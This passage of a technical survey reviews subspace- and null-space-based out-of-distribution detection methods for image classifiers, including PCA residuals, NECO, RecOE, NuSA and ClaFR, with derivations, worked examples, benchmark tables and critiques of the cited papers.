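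However, Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, whereas a detector receives new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not collapse in the same way on test images. Collapse can therefore explain why the subspace is small, but it does not imply that new ID inputs lie in it. This difference between training and test images also makes training residuals a poor guide to the threshold, for the same reason that Westerhuis and colleagues left batches out when they set control limits.

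### Large angles and short features

Guan and colleagues examined the other two premises on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, keeping 256 of its 2,048 feature dimensions. The reconstruction errors of OOD images overlapped heavily with those of ImageNet images on all four test sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), although the researchers had expected the OOD errors to be larger.

They explained this by splitting the error into two factors. Let $\theta(z)$ be the angle between the centred feature $z-\mu$ and its projection onto the principal subspace. The centred feature is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are the projection and the residual, so

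$$S_{\text{res}}(z) = \lVert z-\mu \rVert \, \sin\theta(z)$$

On all four test sets, OOD features tend to make a larger angle with the subspace than in-distribution features do, as expected. A larger angle increases the residual, but OOD features also tend to be shorter, which decreases it.

Suppose a typical ID feature has a centred length of 20 and a sine of 0.4, and a typical OOD feature has a centred length of 13 and a sine of 0.6. Their residuals are 8 and 7.8, so the OOD residual is slightly smaller even though a much larger share of the OOD feature's length lies outside the subspace. The OOD residual is larger only if the ratio of the OOD sine to the ID sine (here 1.5) exceeds the ratio of the ID length to the OOD length (here 1.54).

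To check that the lengths really differ, Guan and colleagues compared mean squared lengths. For ID data this is the sum of the variances of the individual activations. For OOD data there is an extra term, because the OOD mean differs from the ID mean that PCA subtracts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{Var}_{\text{OOD}}(z_i) + (\mu_{\text{OOD},i}-\mu_i)^2\right]$$

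They worried that skewness would distort the variance estimates. The network's activation function replaces negative values with zero, which leaves each activation with a long upper tail. They therefore modelled each activation with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, a normal curve with a different width on each side of its peak. If $\sigma^2$ is the initial estimate and $\epsilon$, between −1 and 1, controls the skew, the variance is

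$$\text{Var}(z_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi}\left[(3\pi-8)\,\epsilon^2+\pi\right]$$

This equals $\sigma^2$ when there is no skew and about $1.45\,\sigma^2$ at the extreme. Guan and colleagues assumed no skew for ID data and the most extreme skew for OOD data, which biases the comparison against their conclusion. The mean squared length was still at least 393.22 for ImageNet-1K, and at most 370.03 for iNaturalist, 335.06 for SUN, 333.76 for Places and 388.19 for Textures.

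The skewness correction was probably unnecessary, since the usual sample variance is unbiased for skewed data too. Dropping the correction would lower the OOD figures and widen the gap, so the conclusion stands. These averages show that OOD features are typically shorter, but they don't show how much the two distributions of lengths overlap, and the margin for Textures is only 1.3%.

Guan and colleagues left open why OOD activations vary less. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* suggests that this is because ID features tend to expand into the simplex arrangement, which carries them farther from the origin than OOD features. If this is right, the same process helps the residual score by concentrating ID features in a few directions and hurts it by making them longer.

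Feature length can affect the score strongly enough to reverse it. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a PCA baseline on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Its AUROC was 87.79% on Textures, 51.98% on iNaturalist, 45.15% on Places and 44.83% on SUN. A value below 50% means that ID images usually score as more unusual than OOD images. The baseline works well only on Textures, the test set whose features are nearly as long as ImageNet's according to Guan and colleagues' bound. This pattern is what the length-and-angle formula would predict, although results from four test sets are only suggestive.

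The remedy that Guan and colleagues propose is to divide the error by the length of the original feature:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(z) = \frac{\lVert r(z)\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

If the two features in the example have original lengths of 32 and 26, their normalised errors are 0.25 and 0.30, so the OOD feature now scores as more unusual. (Dividing by the centred length would give $\sin\theta$ exactly.) On real data the normalised errors tend to be larger for OOD images, but Guan and colleagues describe the separation as "still weak", and they use the normalised error as a multiplier on other scores such as energy.

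The timing of the normalisation seems to matter. In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, rescaling the features to unit length before fitting PCA, which amounts to using a cosine kernel, raised the average AUROC from 57.44% to 83.86%. Guan and colleagues divide by feature length afterwards, which corrects each score but leaves the longest features with the most influence over the subspace.

Distance scores have the same weakness. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance can correlate strongly with feature length and miss OOD inputs whose features are short. Normalising the features first makes many of these inputs detectable.

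### NECO and the share of length inside the subspace

If length is a nuisance, a detector can ask what share of a feature's length lies inside the subspace. This is the idea of Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, whose title is short for "neural collapse-based out-of-distribution detection". They extend neural collapse with a claim about unfamiliar data: as training goes on, the mean OOD feature becomes perpendicular to the mean of every ID class,

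$$\frac{\mu_c^\top \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert} \to 0 \quad \text{for every class } c$$

With CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, the average size of this cosine settled at low values for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-10, and the ViT's values were much lower. In a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the average was already at or below about 0.2 when fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K began, and it fell only slightly from there.

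This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the mean of the OOD features can be perpendicular to a class mean even when the individual features are not, if some point partly towards the class mean and others partly away from it. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the mean does not hold for every OOD input. Such cancellation cannot happen in a ResNet, because its final features have no negative entries. But exact perpendicularity would then require OOD images to activate none of the units that ID classes use, which is hard to believe of a network that has learned general-purpose features such as edges and shapes.

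In its basic form, the score is

$$\text{NECO}(z) = \frac{\lVert U_q^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and high values mean familiar inputs. Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, under neural collapse and their perpendicularity property, the mean OOD feature scores zero and ID features do not. Their proof uses a false lemma, that projection onto a principal subspace preserves right angles. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but both project onto the horizontal axis as $(1, 0)$. The result for the OOD mean still holds if the subspace lies within the span of the class means, because a vector perpendicular to all the class means then has no component in the subspace.

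Despite its different motivation, this score is the length-normalised residual in another form. Without centring, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\text{NECO}(z)^2 + \left(\frac{\lVert z-U_qU_q^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}\right)^2 = 1$$

When one term rises, the other must fall, so for any subspace the two scores rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

The equivalence depends on whether NECO subtracts the training mean from $z$ before projecting. The published formula does not, although it takes its directions from the covariance matrix. The pseudocode applies a fitted PCA model to the feature and divides by the length of the original feature. Standard PCA software subtracts the training mean before it projects, so with it the numerator becomes $\lVert U_q^\top(z-\mu)\rVert$ and the two terms no longer add up to one.

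The difference can change the ranking. Take two dimensions, a training mean of $(10, 0)$ and a retained direction along the horizontal axis.

| Feature | NECO, no centring | Normalised residual | NECO, centred numerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| (20, 8) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

$(10, 2)$ is the more familiar of the two by both the uncentred score and the residual. With a centred numerator it gets the lowest score possible, because its projection falls on the training mean. Distance from the mean within the subspace counts as a sign of familiarity in the centred version, but as a sign of unfamiliarity in T-squared. The centred version can make sense for a collapsed classifier, whose classes surround the overall mean and leave the middle empty. In Ben Ammar and colleagues' plots of CIFAR-10 features, OOD images gather around the centre.

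For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues also multiply the score by the largest logit, which adds evidence about the classes. They report the effect of this factor for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, three of which are transformers (ViT, SwinV2 and DeiT). The table gives the mean AUROC over ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places.

| Network | Plain residual | NECO without the logit | Largest logit alone | NECO with the logit |
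|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.85% | 91.51% | 92.99% | 94.05% |
| SwinV2-B/16 | 73.47% | 78.31% | 76.75% | 80.56% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 77.18% | 60.10% | 75.86% | 77.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.48% | 71.85% | 69.54% | 78.89% |

The product beats both of its factors on every network, so the geometric factor adds information that the logit lacks. Used alone, however, the geometric factor loses to the largest logit on ViT and to the plain residual on ResNet-50, and on DeiT it scores 17 points below the residual.

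Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training, in which the network learns partly from another network's outputs, may hinder collapse. They also point out that ViT features have only 768 dimensions, while a simplex with 1,000 classes needs 999. But the unaided score also does poorly on the ResNet-50, whose features have 2,048 dimensions.

The NECO figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the subspace dimension separately for each OOD test set to minimise FPR95. For ViT, they used 140 dimensions on ImageNet-O and 490 on iNaturalist. This tuning isn't possible in deployment, where the kind of OOD input isn't known in advance. Their plots show fairly stable performance above a certain dimension, and they suggest keeping enough components to explain at least 90% of the ID variance, so the bias may be small.

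In their experiments on smaller images, Ben Ammar and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. The plain residual had an AUROC of 45.99%, below the 50% expected from chance. NECO reached 70.26%, but softmax confidence did better, at 75.35%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the similarity of the two datasets' classes, which brings their features close together.

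### Training a network so that outliers leave the subspace

All the methods so far leave the network unchanged. RecOE, a method from Shen and colleagues, changes the network so that the premises hold. It is a form of outlier exposure, in which developers fine-tune a classifier on its usual training data together with auxiliary outliers that stand in for OOD inputs. Standard outlier exposure teaches the network to spread its predicted probabilities evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier, whereas RecOE works on the features.

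It learns two subspaces of equal dimension, one for ID features with basis $U_{\text{in}}$ and one for outlier features with basis $U_{\text{aux}}$. It first rescales each feature to unit length, then subtracts the mean that belongs to the subspace in question. The squared reconstruction error in subspace $j$ is

$$E_j(z) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_jU_j^\top \hat z_j\rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_j = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\mu_j, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\}$$

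Three losses shape the subspaces and the network together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} E_{\text{in}} + \sum_{\text{outliers}} E_{\text{aux}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{ID}} \max(0,\, m-E_{\text{aux}}) + \sum_{\text{outliers}} \max(0,\, m-E_{\text{in}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \lVert U_{\text{in}}^\top U_{\text{aux}}\rVert_F^2$$

The fitting loss makes each subspace reproduce its own data well. The separation loss penalises a feature if its reconstruction error in the opposite subspace is below a margin $m$, which pushes outliers out of the ID subspace and ID features out of the outlier subspace. The orthogonality loss discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted sum of these three losses. It starts with half the final number of directions and adds the rest in stages.

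For a new input, the score is the difference between the two errors, with high values for familiar inputs:

$$S_{\text{RecOE}}(z) = E_{\text{aux}}(z) - E_{\text{in}}(z)$$

One setting changes what the separation loss does. For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues use $m = 5$. A unit vector minus an average of unit vectors has a length of at most 2, so the squared error can never exceed 4 and no feature ever reaches the margin. The maximum in the formula then has no effect, and the two main losses simplify to

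$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{\text{outliers}} S_{\text{RecOE}} - \sum_{\text{ID}} S_{\text{RecOE}} + \text{constant}$$

On ImageNet, RecOE directly trains the network to give high detection scores to in-distribution images and low scores to the auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-10, the margin is 0.5, which features can reach.

The outliers for CIFAR-10 come from Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet-1K come from ImageNet-21K-P, a processed version of ImageNet-21K. The table gives averages over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K.

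| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC | ImageNet-1K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 74.82% | 69.84% | 57.44% | 84.36% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 95.90% | 19.56% | 88.14% | 49.54% |
| Standard outlier exposure | 97.53% | 13.76% | 81.58% | 61.94% |
| RecOE | 98.68% | 4.36% | 91.06% | 36.32% |

RecOE has the best average results of all the methods tested on both datasets, and its classification accuracy nearly matches that of standard outlier exposure. When Shen and colleagues removed one loss at a time on CIFAR-10, removing the separation loss did the most harm, raising FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%. FPR95 was 14.89% without the fitting loss and 4.77% without the orthogonality loss. The network therefore has to learn to map outliers outside the ID subspace, in addition to fitting that subspace well.

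On ImageNet, most of the improvement over PCA can be had without retraining the network. Normalising features before PCA raises the average AUROC from 57.44% to 83.86%. A light version of RecOE, which learns the two subspaces from ID images and outliers but leaves the network unchanged, reaches 88.18%, about level with Mahalanobis++. Full training, which also fine-tunes the network, adds another 2.9 points. Some of that gain may come from a better classifier overall, since fine-tuning also raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.72% to 75.69%.

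The second subspace adds even less. A version trained and tested with only the ID subspace reached 90.58%, half a point below the full method. This supports the original residual idea, since the error in a single ID subspace is nearly as informative as the contrast between two once training has shaped the features.

It is unclear how far these results depend on the choice of outliers. On ImageNet, RecOE's AUROC is 98.39% on iNaturalist, 91.29% on SUN and 85.74% on Places, higher than the other methods for which Shen and colleagues give individual results. On Textures it is 88.80%, compared with 98.82% for Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. RecOE's FPR95 on Textures is 55.08%, worse than the 46.05% of plain PCA. RecOE probably does worse on Textures because ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs of objects, animals and plants, from which the network learns little about bare patterns.

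RecOE's lead on near-OOD inputs also calls for caution. Its AUROC is 88.51%, compared with 82.30% for VPC, the strongest earlier method in that test. If the test follows the OpenOOD grouping, some of its data (SSB-Hard) comes from ImageNet-21K, the same source as the auxiliary outliers.

Shen and colleagues also tested a less favourable set of outliers by splitting ImageNet-1K into 100 ID classes and 800 outlier classes. RecOE's AUROC was then 80.78%, five points below the 85.78% of standard outlier exposure, although its FPR95 was better (63.57% against 69.17%). They take this as a sign that the method does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set such as ImageNet-21K-P, but the fall in AUROC suggests that its advantage over simpler training depends considerably on one. They also note that there is no guarantee yet for OOD inputs unlike those seen in training. The separation loss acts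 only on the auxiliary outliers, so whether a new kind of input leaves the ID subspace depends on how much its features resemble those of the outliers.

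## The null space of the classifier's weights

The subspaces in the previous sections all came from the features of training images. The classifier's last layer supplies another one, and finding it takes no data at all. A vector $v$ lies in the null space of the classifier weights if $W^\top v = 0$. Adding any multiple $a$ of it to a feature leaves every logit unchanged:

$$W^\top(z+av)+b = W^\top z + a\,W^\top v + b = W^\top z+b$$

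Moving any distance along a null-space direction $v$ leaves the logits unchanged, so softmax confidence, the energy score and every other score computed from the logits also stay the same. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) based a detector on this argument in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*.

For example, take three activations and two classes, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

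The feature $(2, 0, 3)$ has logits 5 and 3. Adding $3v$ gives $(5, 3, 0)$, which has the same logits and therefore the same softmax confidence (88%) and energy score (5.13). If familiar images always activate the third unit strongly and the second hardly at all, then $(5, 3, 0)$ is unusual, but no threshold on a logit-based score can separate it from $(2, 0, 3)$.

Cook and colleagues extend the argument to hidden layers. They state that if an input's activations lie in the null space of some later layer, adding that input to an ordinary one won't change the output. This doesn't follow, because the layers in between are nonlinear, so the activations of a sum of two inputs are not the sum of their activations. Instead, the difference between the two inputs' activations has to lie in the null space. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) states this condition for the last layer, where an ID and an OOD input have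 identical energy scores when the difference between their features lies in that layer's null space.

### How many directions the logits miss

The null space has $N - \text{rank}(W)$ dimensions, where $N$ is the length of the feature vector. The rank cannot exceed the number of classes $C$, so when $N > C$, the feature vector can change along at least $N - C$ independent directions without affecting the logits.

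| Network | Features | Classes | Unseen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet-1K | 1,280 | 1,000 | at least 280 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | at least 502 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | at least 412 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 768 | 1,000 | generally none |

The vision transformer has no null space because 1,000 weight vectors in a 768-dimensional space will normally span all of it.

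Softmax also ignores the direction that raises every logit by the same amount, although the energy score responds to it. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that in many trained networks this is almost exactly the direction with the smallest non-zero effect on the logits. This is expected because training shrinks the sum of the class weight vectors. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)z$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $y_c$ sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero, and only weight decay, the penalty on large weights, changes the sum of the weight vectors.

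Zöngür and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images should differ from familiar ones along the null space, which doesn't follow from its existence alone. The classification loss has no gradient along the null space, so training doesn't push features there towards the known classes. They argue that the network therefore behaves much like a random one in those directions, and a random network still encodes a good deal about its input. This comparison probably goes too far, since every update to the earlier layers changes the null-space part of the feature as a side effect.

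Their experiments still support the main point. They kept only the null-space component of each feature and scored an image by its average cosine similarity to the most similar components in a sample of training images. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, this score had an AUROC of 92.20% on far-OOD images, compared with 89.47% for the energy score. A detector that uses only the information the logits miss can therefore outperform one that uses all the logits. On near-OOD images, the null-space score did much worse than the energy score, with an AUROC of 66.43% compared with 75.89%. The null space seems to contain evidence of large shifts but much less evidence of new classes that resemble the known ones.

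Adding directions with a small effect on the logits made the subspace slightly larger and gave a similar result (92.74% far-OOD and 67.51% near-OOD). With this larger subspace, the score averaged 89.90% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures on the ResNet-50 but only 76.20% on MobileNetV2, although MobileNetV2 reached 96.42% on Textures. MobileNetV2's average may be lower partly because it has about a quarter as many directions with no effect on the logits, but two networks are not enough to tell.

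### The null space and the complement of the principal subspace

It is easy to confuse the null space with the complement of the principal subspace, the set of directions that PCA discards. Ben Ammar and colleagues call the PCA complement a "null space" when they describe another method. But the classifier's weights alone determine the null space, and the variance of the training features determines the complement. A direction can belong to either, both or neither:

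| | Training features vary a lot along it | Training features hardly vary along it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving along it changes the logits | Neither | PCA complement only |
| Moving along it leaves the logits unchanged | Null space only | Both |

(An older literature uses the term in yet another sense. Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, look for a space in which all training samples of a class map to a single point, so theirs depends on the data too.)

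Under neural collapse, the class weights span nearly the same few directions as the training features, so the two spaces nearly coincide. If PCA keeps $C-1$ directions, both methods discard roughly the same directions. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* reports that ID features begin to cluster towards the weight vectors early in the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

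Weight decay helps to explain the alignment, and also why it can fail. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) derives the gradient for the weight $W_{jc}$ that connects feature direction $j$ to class $c$. When direction $j$ has the same average in every class, and the classes are equal in size, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{jc}} = \text{Cov}(p_c, z_j) + \eta\, W_{jc}$$

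where $\eta$ is the strength of the weight decay. If the weight is positive, a larger activation tends to raise the probability of the class, so one would expect the covariance to be positive as well, and likewise for negative weights. Gradient descent then shrinks the weight towards zero. So the directions that lose their weights are those that do not separate the class averages, and these may or may not have low variance. If images of one class still differ greatly from one another along such a direction, PCA will keep it even though the classifier ignores it.

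The direction that raises all logits equally is a real case of this. In a ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues found that it overlaps with many high-variance directions of the features, and most of all with the single highest one. They then compared different choices of subspace for their cosine score on the same network:

| Subspace | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complement of the first 512 PCA directions | 64.10% | 71.55% |
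| The same, after moving the softmax-invariant direction into the complement | 65.68% | 90.62% |
| Exact null space | 66.43% | 92.20% |
| Directions with little or no effect on the logits | 67.51% | 92.74% |

Moving one direction raised far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. This direction can't be the full explanation, because the exact null space excludes it and does even better. The comparison also concerns cosine similarity within each subspace, so it doesn't show that the length of the PCA residual is a poor score. On other networks, that length does well.

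### NuSA

Cook and colleagues turned the null-space argument into a score called NuSA, for null space analysis. Let $P_W$ be the projection onto the span of the class weight vectors, which is the part of feature space that the logits depend on:

$$P_W = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top, \qquad \text{NuSA}(z) = \frac{\lVert P_W z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and that span. It equals 1 if the feature has no null-space component and 0 if the feature lies entirely in the null space. In the example above, $(2, 0, 3)$ scores 0.99 and $(5, 3, 0)$ scores 0.61, so NuSA separates two features that have identical logits. But the score does not account for how large the null-space component usually is. If familiar images also have large ones, a low score is little evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

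NuSA was originally a training method as well as a score. Cook and colleagues add the ratio to the classification loss, summed over all fully connected layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \gamma \sum_{l} \frac{\lVert P_{W_l} z_l\rVert}{\lVert z_l\rVert}$$

Here $z_l$ is the input to layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is 0.1 in the experiments. At test time, the detector accepts an input if its ratio is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

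The loss and the test rule conflict. Training minimises the loss, so with a positive $\gamma$ it lowers the ratio on training images, but the detector rejects images with low ratios. Suppose training lowered the ratio of the known classes from 0.9 to 0.5 while unknown classes stayed at 0.7. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would then reject the known classes and accept the unknown ones.

The accompanying text doesn't resolve this. It first describes the approach as maximising the projection of training samples into the null space, which agrees with the printed loss, but then describes the idea as pushing everything except the known classes into the null space, which agrees with the test rule. *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition* (Cook, Khoury and colleagues, 2023), a later application to sonar, describes minimising the information in the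 null space. This points towards the test rule and would require a minus sign in front of the added term. The abstract of *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections* (Cook, 2025) mentions only "controlling" the size of the projections, which fits either sign.

Ordinary training also provides some indirect evidence. Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023), in *Quantifying Overfitting*, report that networks that do not overfit tend to move features away from a null space, although they use the null space of only the incorrect classes' weights. The minus sign is therefore more likely to be the intended one, but none of this establishes which sign produced the 2020 results.

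Those results come from CIFAR-10. Cook and colleagues took features from a WideResNet, a convolutional network, and trained a small fully connected classifier on some of the ten classes, treating the rest as outliers. Their main comparison averages results over all 252 ways of choosing five known classes. NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others: angle-based outlier detection (which uses the angles and distances between data points), k-nearest neighbours, and the local outlier factor (which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours). Adding the NuSA term had almost no effect on classification accuracy.

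The WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes, including those that later served as unknowns. Its features already separated the classes well, so the test is easier than detecting classes that were absent from all training. Every method had this advantage, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute performance. Cook and colleagues also note that, in one split, NuSA seems to separate the means of known and unknown classes more widely than the methods that beat it. This means little, because the scores have different units and NuSA's two distributions overlap.

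Without the training term, NuSA is a post-hoc score that applies to any trained classifier, and the question of the sign does not arise. Wang and colleagues tested this version in their 2022 work on virtual logits, using BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K. They first moved the origin to absorb the bias term, which changes only the part of the feature that affects the logits. NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, compared with 86.92% for the best method based on logits or softmax probabilities, although the principal-subspace residual did better than both. So in this network, at least, familiar images tend to have higher ratios. But the ratio can also fall because the part of the feature that affects the logits shrinks, so NuSA's success is less direct evidence that the null space is informative than the cosine experiment of Zöngür and colleagues.

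### ClaFR

Five years after NuSA, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a very similar score called ClaFR, for classifier-based feature reconstruction. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the weights:

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in feature space, and the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of logits. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the logits depend on $u_i$, since moving a feature by a distance $d$ along $u_i$ moves the vector of logits by $\sigma_i d$. ClaFR keeps the first $m$ directions, enough for their singular values to make up about 90% of the total, and places them in a matrix $U_m$. It then rescales the feature to unit length and takes the length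 of its projection:

$$S_{\text{ClaFR}}(z) = \frac{\lVert U_m^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

High scores mean familiar inputs. The last line of the published pseudocode uses the raw feature instead of the rescaled one. This is presumably a slip, because it would leave the rescaling step with no effect. The rescaling also matters for the method's name, because it makes the projection and the reconstruction error give the same ranking, as in the uncentred form of NECO. Without it, doubling a feature's length would double both, and the score would no longer be equivalent to a reconstruction error.

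ClaFR is NuSA's ratio with a truncated weight matrix. If $m$ equals the rank of $W$, the columns of $U_m$ span the same space as the class weights, so $U_mU_m^\top = P_W$ and the two scores are identical. For a smaller $m$, let $W_m$ be the sum above cut off after $m$ terms. Its columns span exactly the directions in $U_m$, so

$$S_{\text{ClaFR}}(z;\, W) = \text{NuSA}(z;\, W_m)$$

where NuSA uses the projection onto the column space of $W_m$.

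Wang, Lu and colleagues present independence from training data as ClaFR's main advantage over earlier decomposition methods, among which they count NuSA. But the post-hoc NuSA ratio also needs nothing except the weights. The new element is the truncation, and their comparison does not include NuSA, which would have been the obvious baseline. They do report that ClaFR performs consistently well with cut-offs between about 80% and 95%. (Setting the threshold still takes some ID data, whichever score one uses.)

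The table gives ClaFR's AUROC on ImageNet-1K next to that of the energy score, from the same experiments.

| Test set | ResNet-50, ClaFR | ResNet-50, energy | MobileNet, ClaFR | MobileNet, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 90.06% | 88.91% | 89.02% | 82.01% |
| iNaturalist | 95.37% | 94.17% | 89.16% | 85.21% |
| Places | 86.58% | 82.70% | 82.62% | 78.31% |
| Textures | 95.66% | 88.89% | 88.68% | 80.55% |
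| ImageNet-O | 78.42% | 70.38% | 68.71% | 49.18% |

ClaFR's reported average AUROC is 89.32% on ResNet-50 (the five figures average 89.22%) and 83.63% on MobileNet, with average FPR95 of 41.82% and 54.21%. These are the best averages in the comparison. The next best AUROCs are 86.99% for NECO on ResNet-50 and 82.85% on MobileNet for ASH, which prunes activations before computing the logits.

On both networks, the gains over energy are largest on ImageNet-O and Textures. The gain on Textures is expected from the null-space argument, given how well NuSA did there. The gain on ImageNet-O is less impressive, because the way its images were selected put logit-based scores at a disadvantage. The ResNet-50 was also unusual because Wang, Lu and colleagues trained it with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in feature space. This probably concentrates familiar features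 in fewer directions, so an ordinary ResNet-50 might give a weaker result.

On CIFAR, ClaFR's advantage almost disappears. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over CIFAR-100 and SVHN was 96.29%, against 96.01% for NECO. Its FPR95 of 23.49% was worse than ASH's 21.19%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its average AUROC over CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 82.82%, against 82.57% for ASH. ClaFR did much better on SVHN (90.36%) than on CIFAR-10 (75.29%).

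However, ClaFR is much faster than kNN and uses far less storage. Wang, Lu and colleagues measured about 0.012 milliseconds per image and 12 MiB for ClaFR, compared with 8.26 milliseconds and 20 GiB for kNN.

### Truncation when the null space is empty

On a ViT-B/16, the class weights normally span the whole feature space, so $P_Wz = z$ and NuSA is exactly 1 for every image. It therefore cannot detect out-of-distribution inputs. ClaFR scores still vary between images because truncation discards directions that the logits depend on only weakly.

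Suppose there are two activations and three classes, with weight vectors $(2, 0.1)$, $(-2, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.2)$. The singular values are 2.83 and 0.24, and the first makes up 92% of their sum, so ClaFR keeps only the horizontal direction.

| Feature | Logits | NuSA | ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6, −6, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 6.4, −5.6, −0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The second feature is much farther from the retained direction, but its logits are almost the same. The extra distance now affects the logits, but the effect is small enough for a logit-based score to miss.

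A 90% cut-off always discards some directions that affect the logits. The largest singular values come first, so the first 90% of the directions must hold at least 90% of the total. In a 768-dimensional ViT, ClaFR keeps at most 692 directions and discards at least 76. On a ResNet-50, it discards at least 99 of the 1,000 directions that affect the logits, plus the 1,048 that don't.

There is some evidence that these faint directions matter. The earlier, 2024 version of *FEVER-OOD* tries to remove the blind spot during training instead of using it for detection. It builds on VOS, which trains a classifier with synthetic outliers and has an average FPR95 of 72.44% over five OOD test sets. Reducing the size of the null space left this practically unchanged, at 72.56%. Also regularising the smallest singular value, which addresses directions that the classifier nearly ignores, lowered it to 63.51%.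 That regularisation alone gave 67.71%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues did not test ClaFR on a vision transformer, but Zöngür and colleagues tested their own truncated subspace on a ViT-B/16, combined with GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities. AUROC rose from 76.30% to 78.45% on near-OOD images and from 91.35% to 91.62% on far-OOD images. These gains are small, and part of them may come from applying GEN to a truncated feature.

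*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) avoids the problem of dimensions differently. It removes only the feature's component along the predicted class's weight vector, which leaves 767 directions in a ViT-B/16. The predicted class's logit doesn't depend on the remainder, but the other 999 logits still do, so the paper's description of the remainder as what the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class's logit.

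## Virtual-logit matching and other scores that add class evidence

The length of the residual does not indicate which class an input resembles, and the logits do not change when the features move in the null space. Suppose two classes have features clustered around $(10, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 10, 0)$, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two activations, and the two logits equal those activations.

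| Feature | Residual length | Logits | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 10, 0 | 10.0 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 0 | 5, 5 | 5.7 |
| (10, 0, 6) | 6 | 10, 0 | 10.0 |

The feature $(5, 5, 0)$ lies halfway between the classes and belongs to neither. Its residual is zero, so only the energy score can flag it. The feature $(10, 0, 6)$ has the same logits as a typical member of the first class, so only the residual can flag it.

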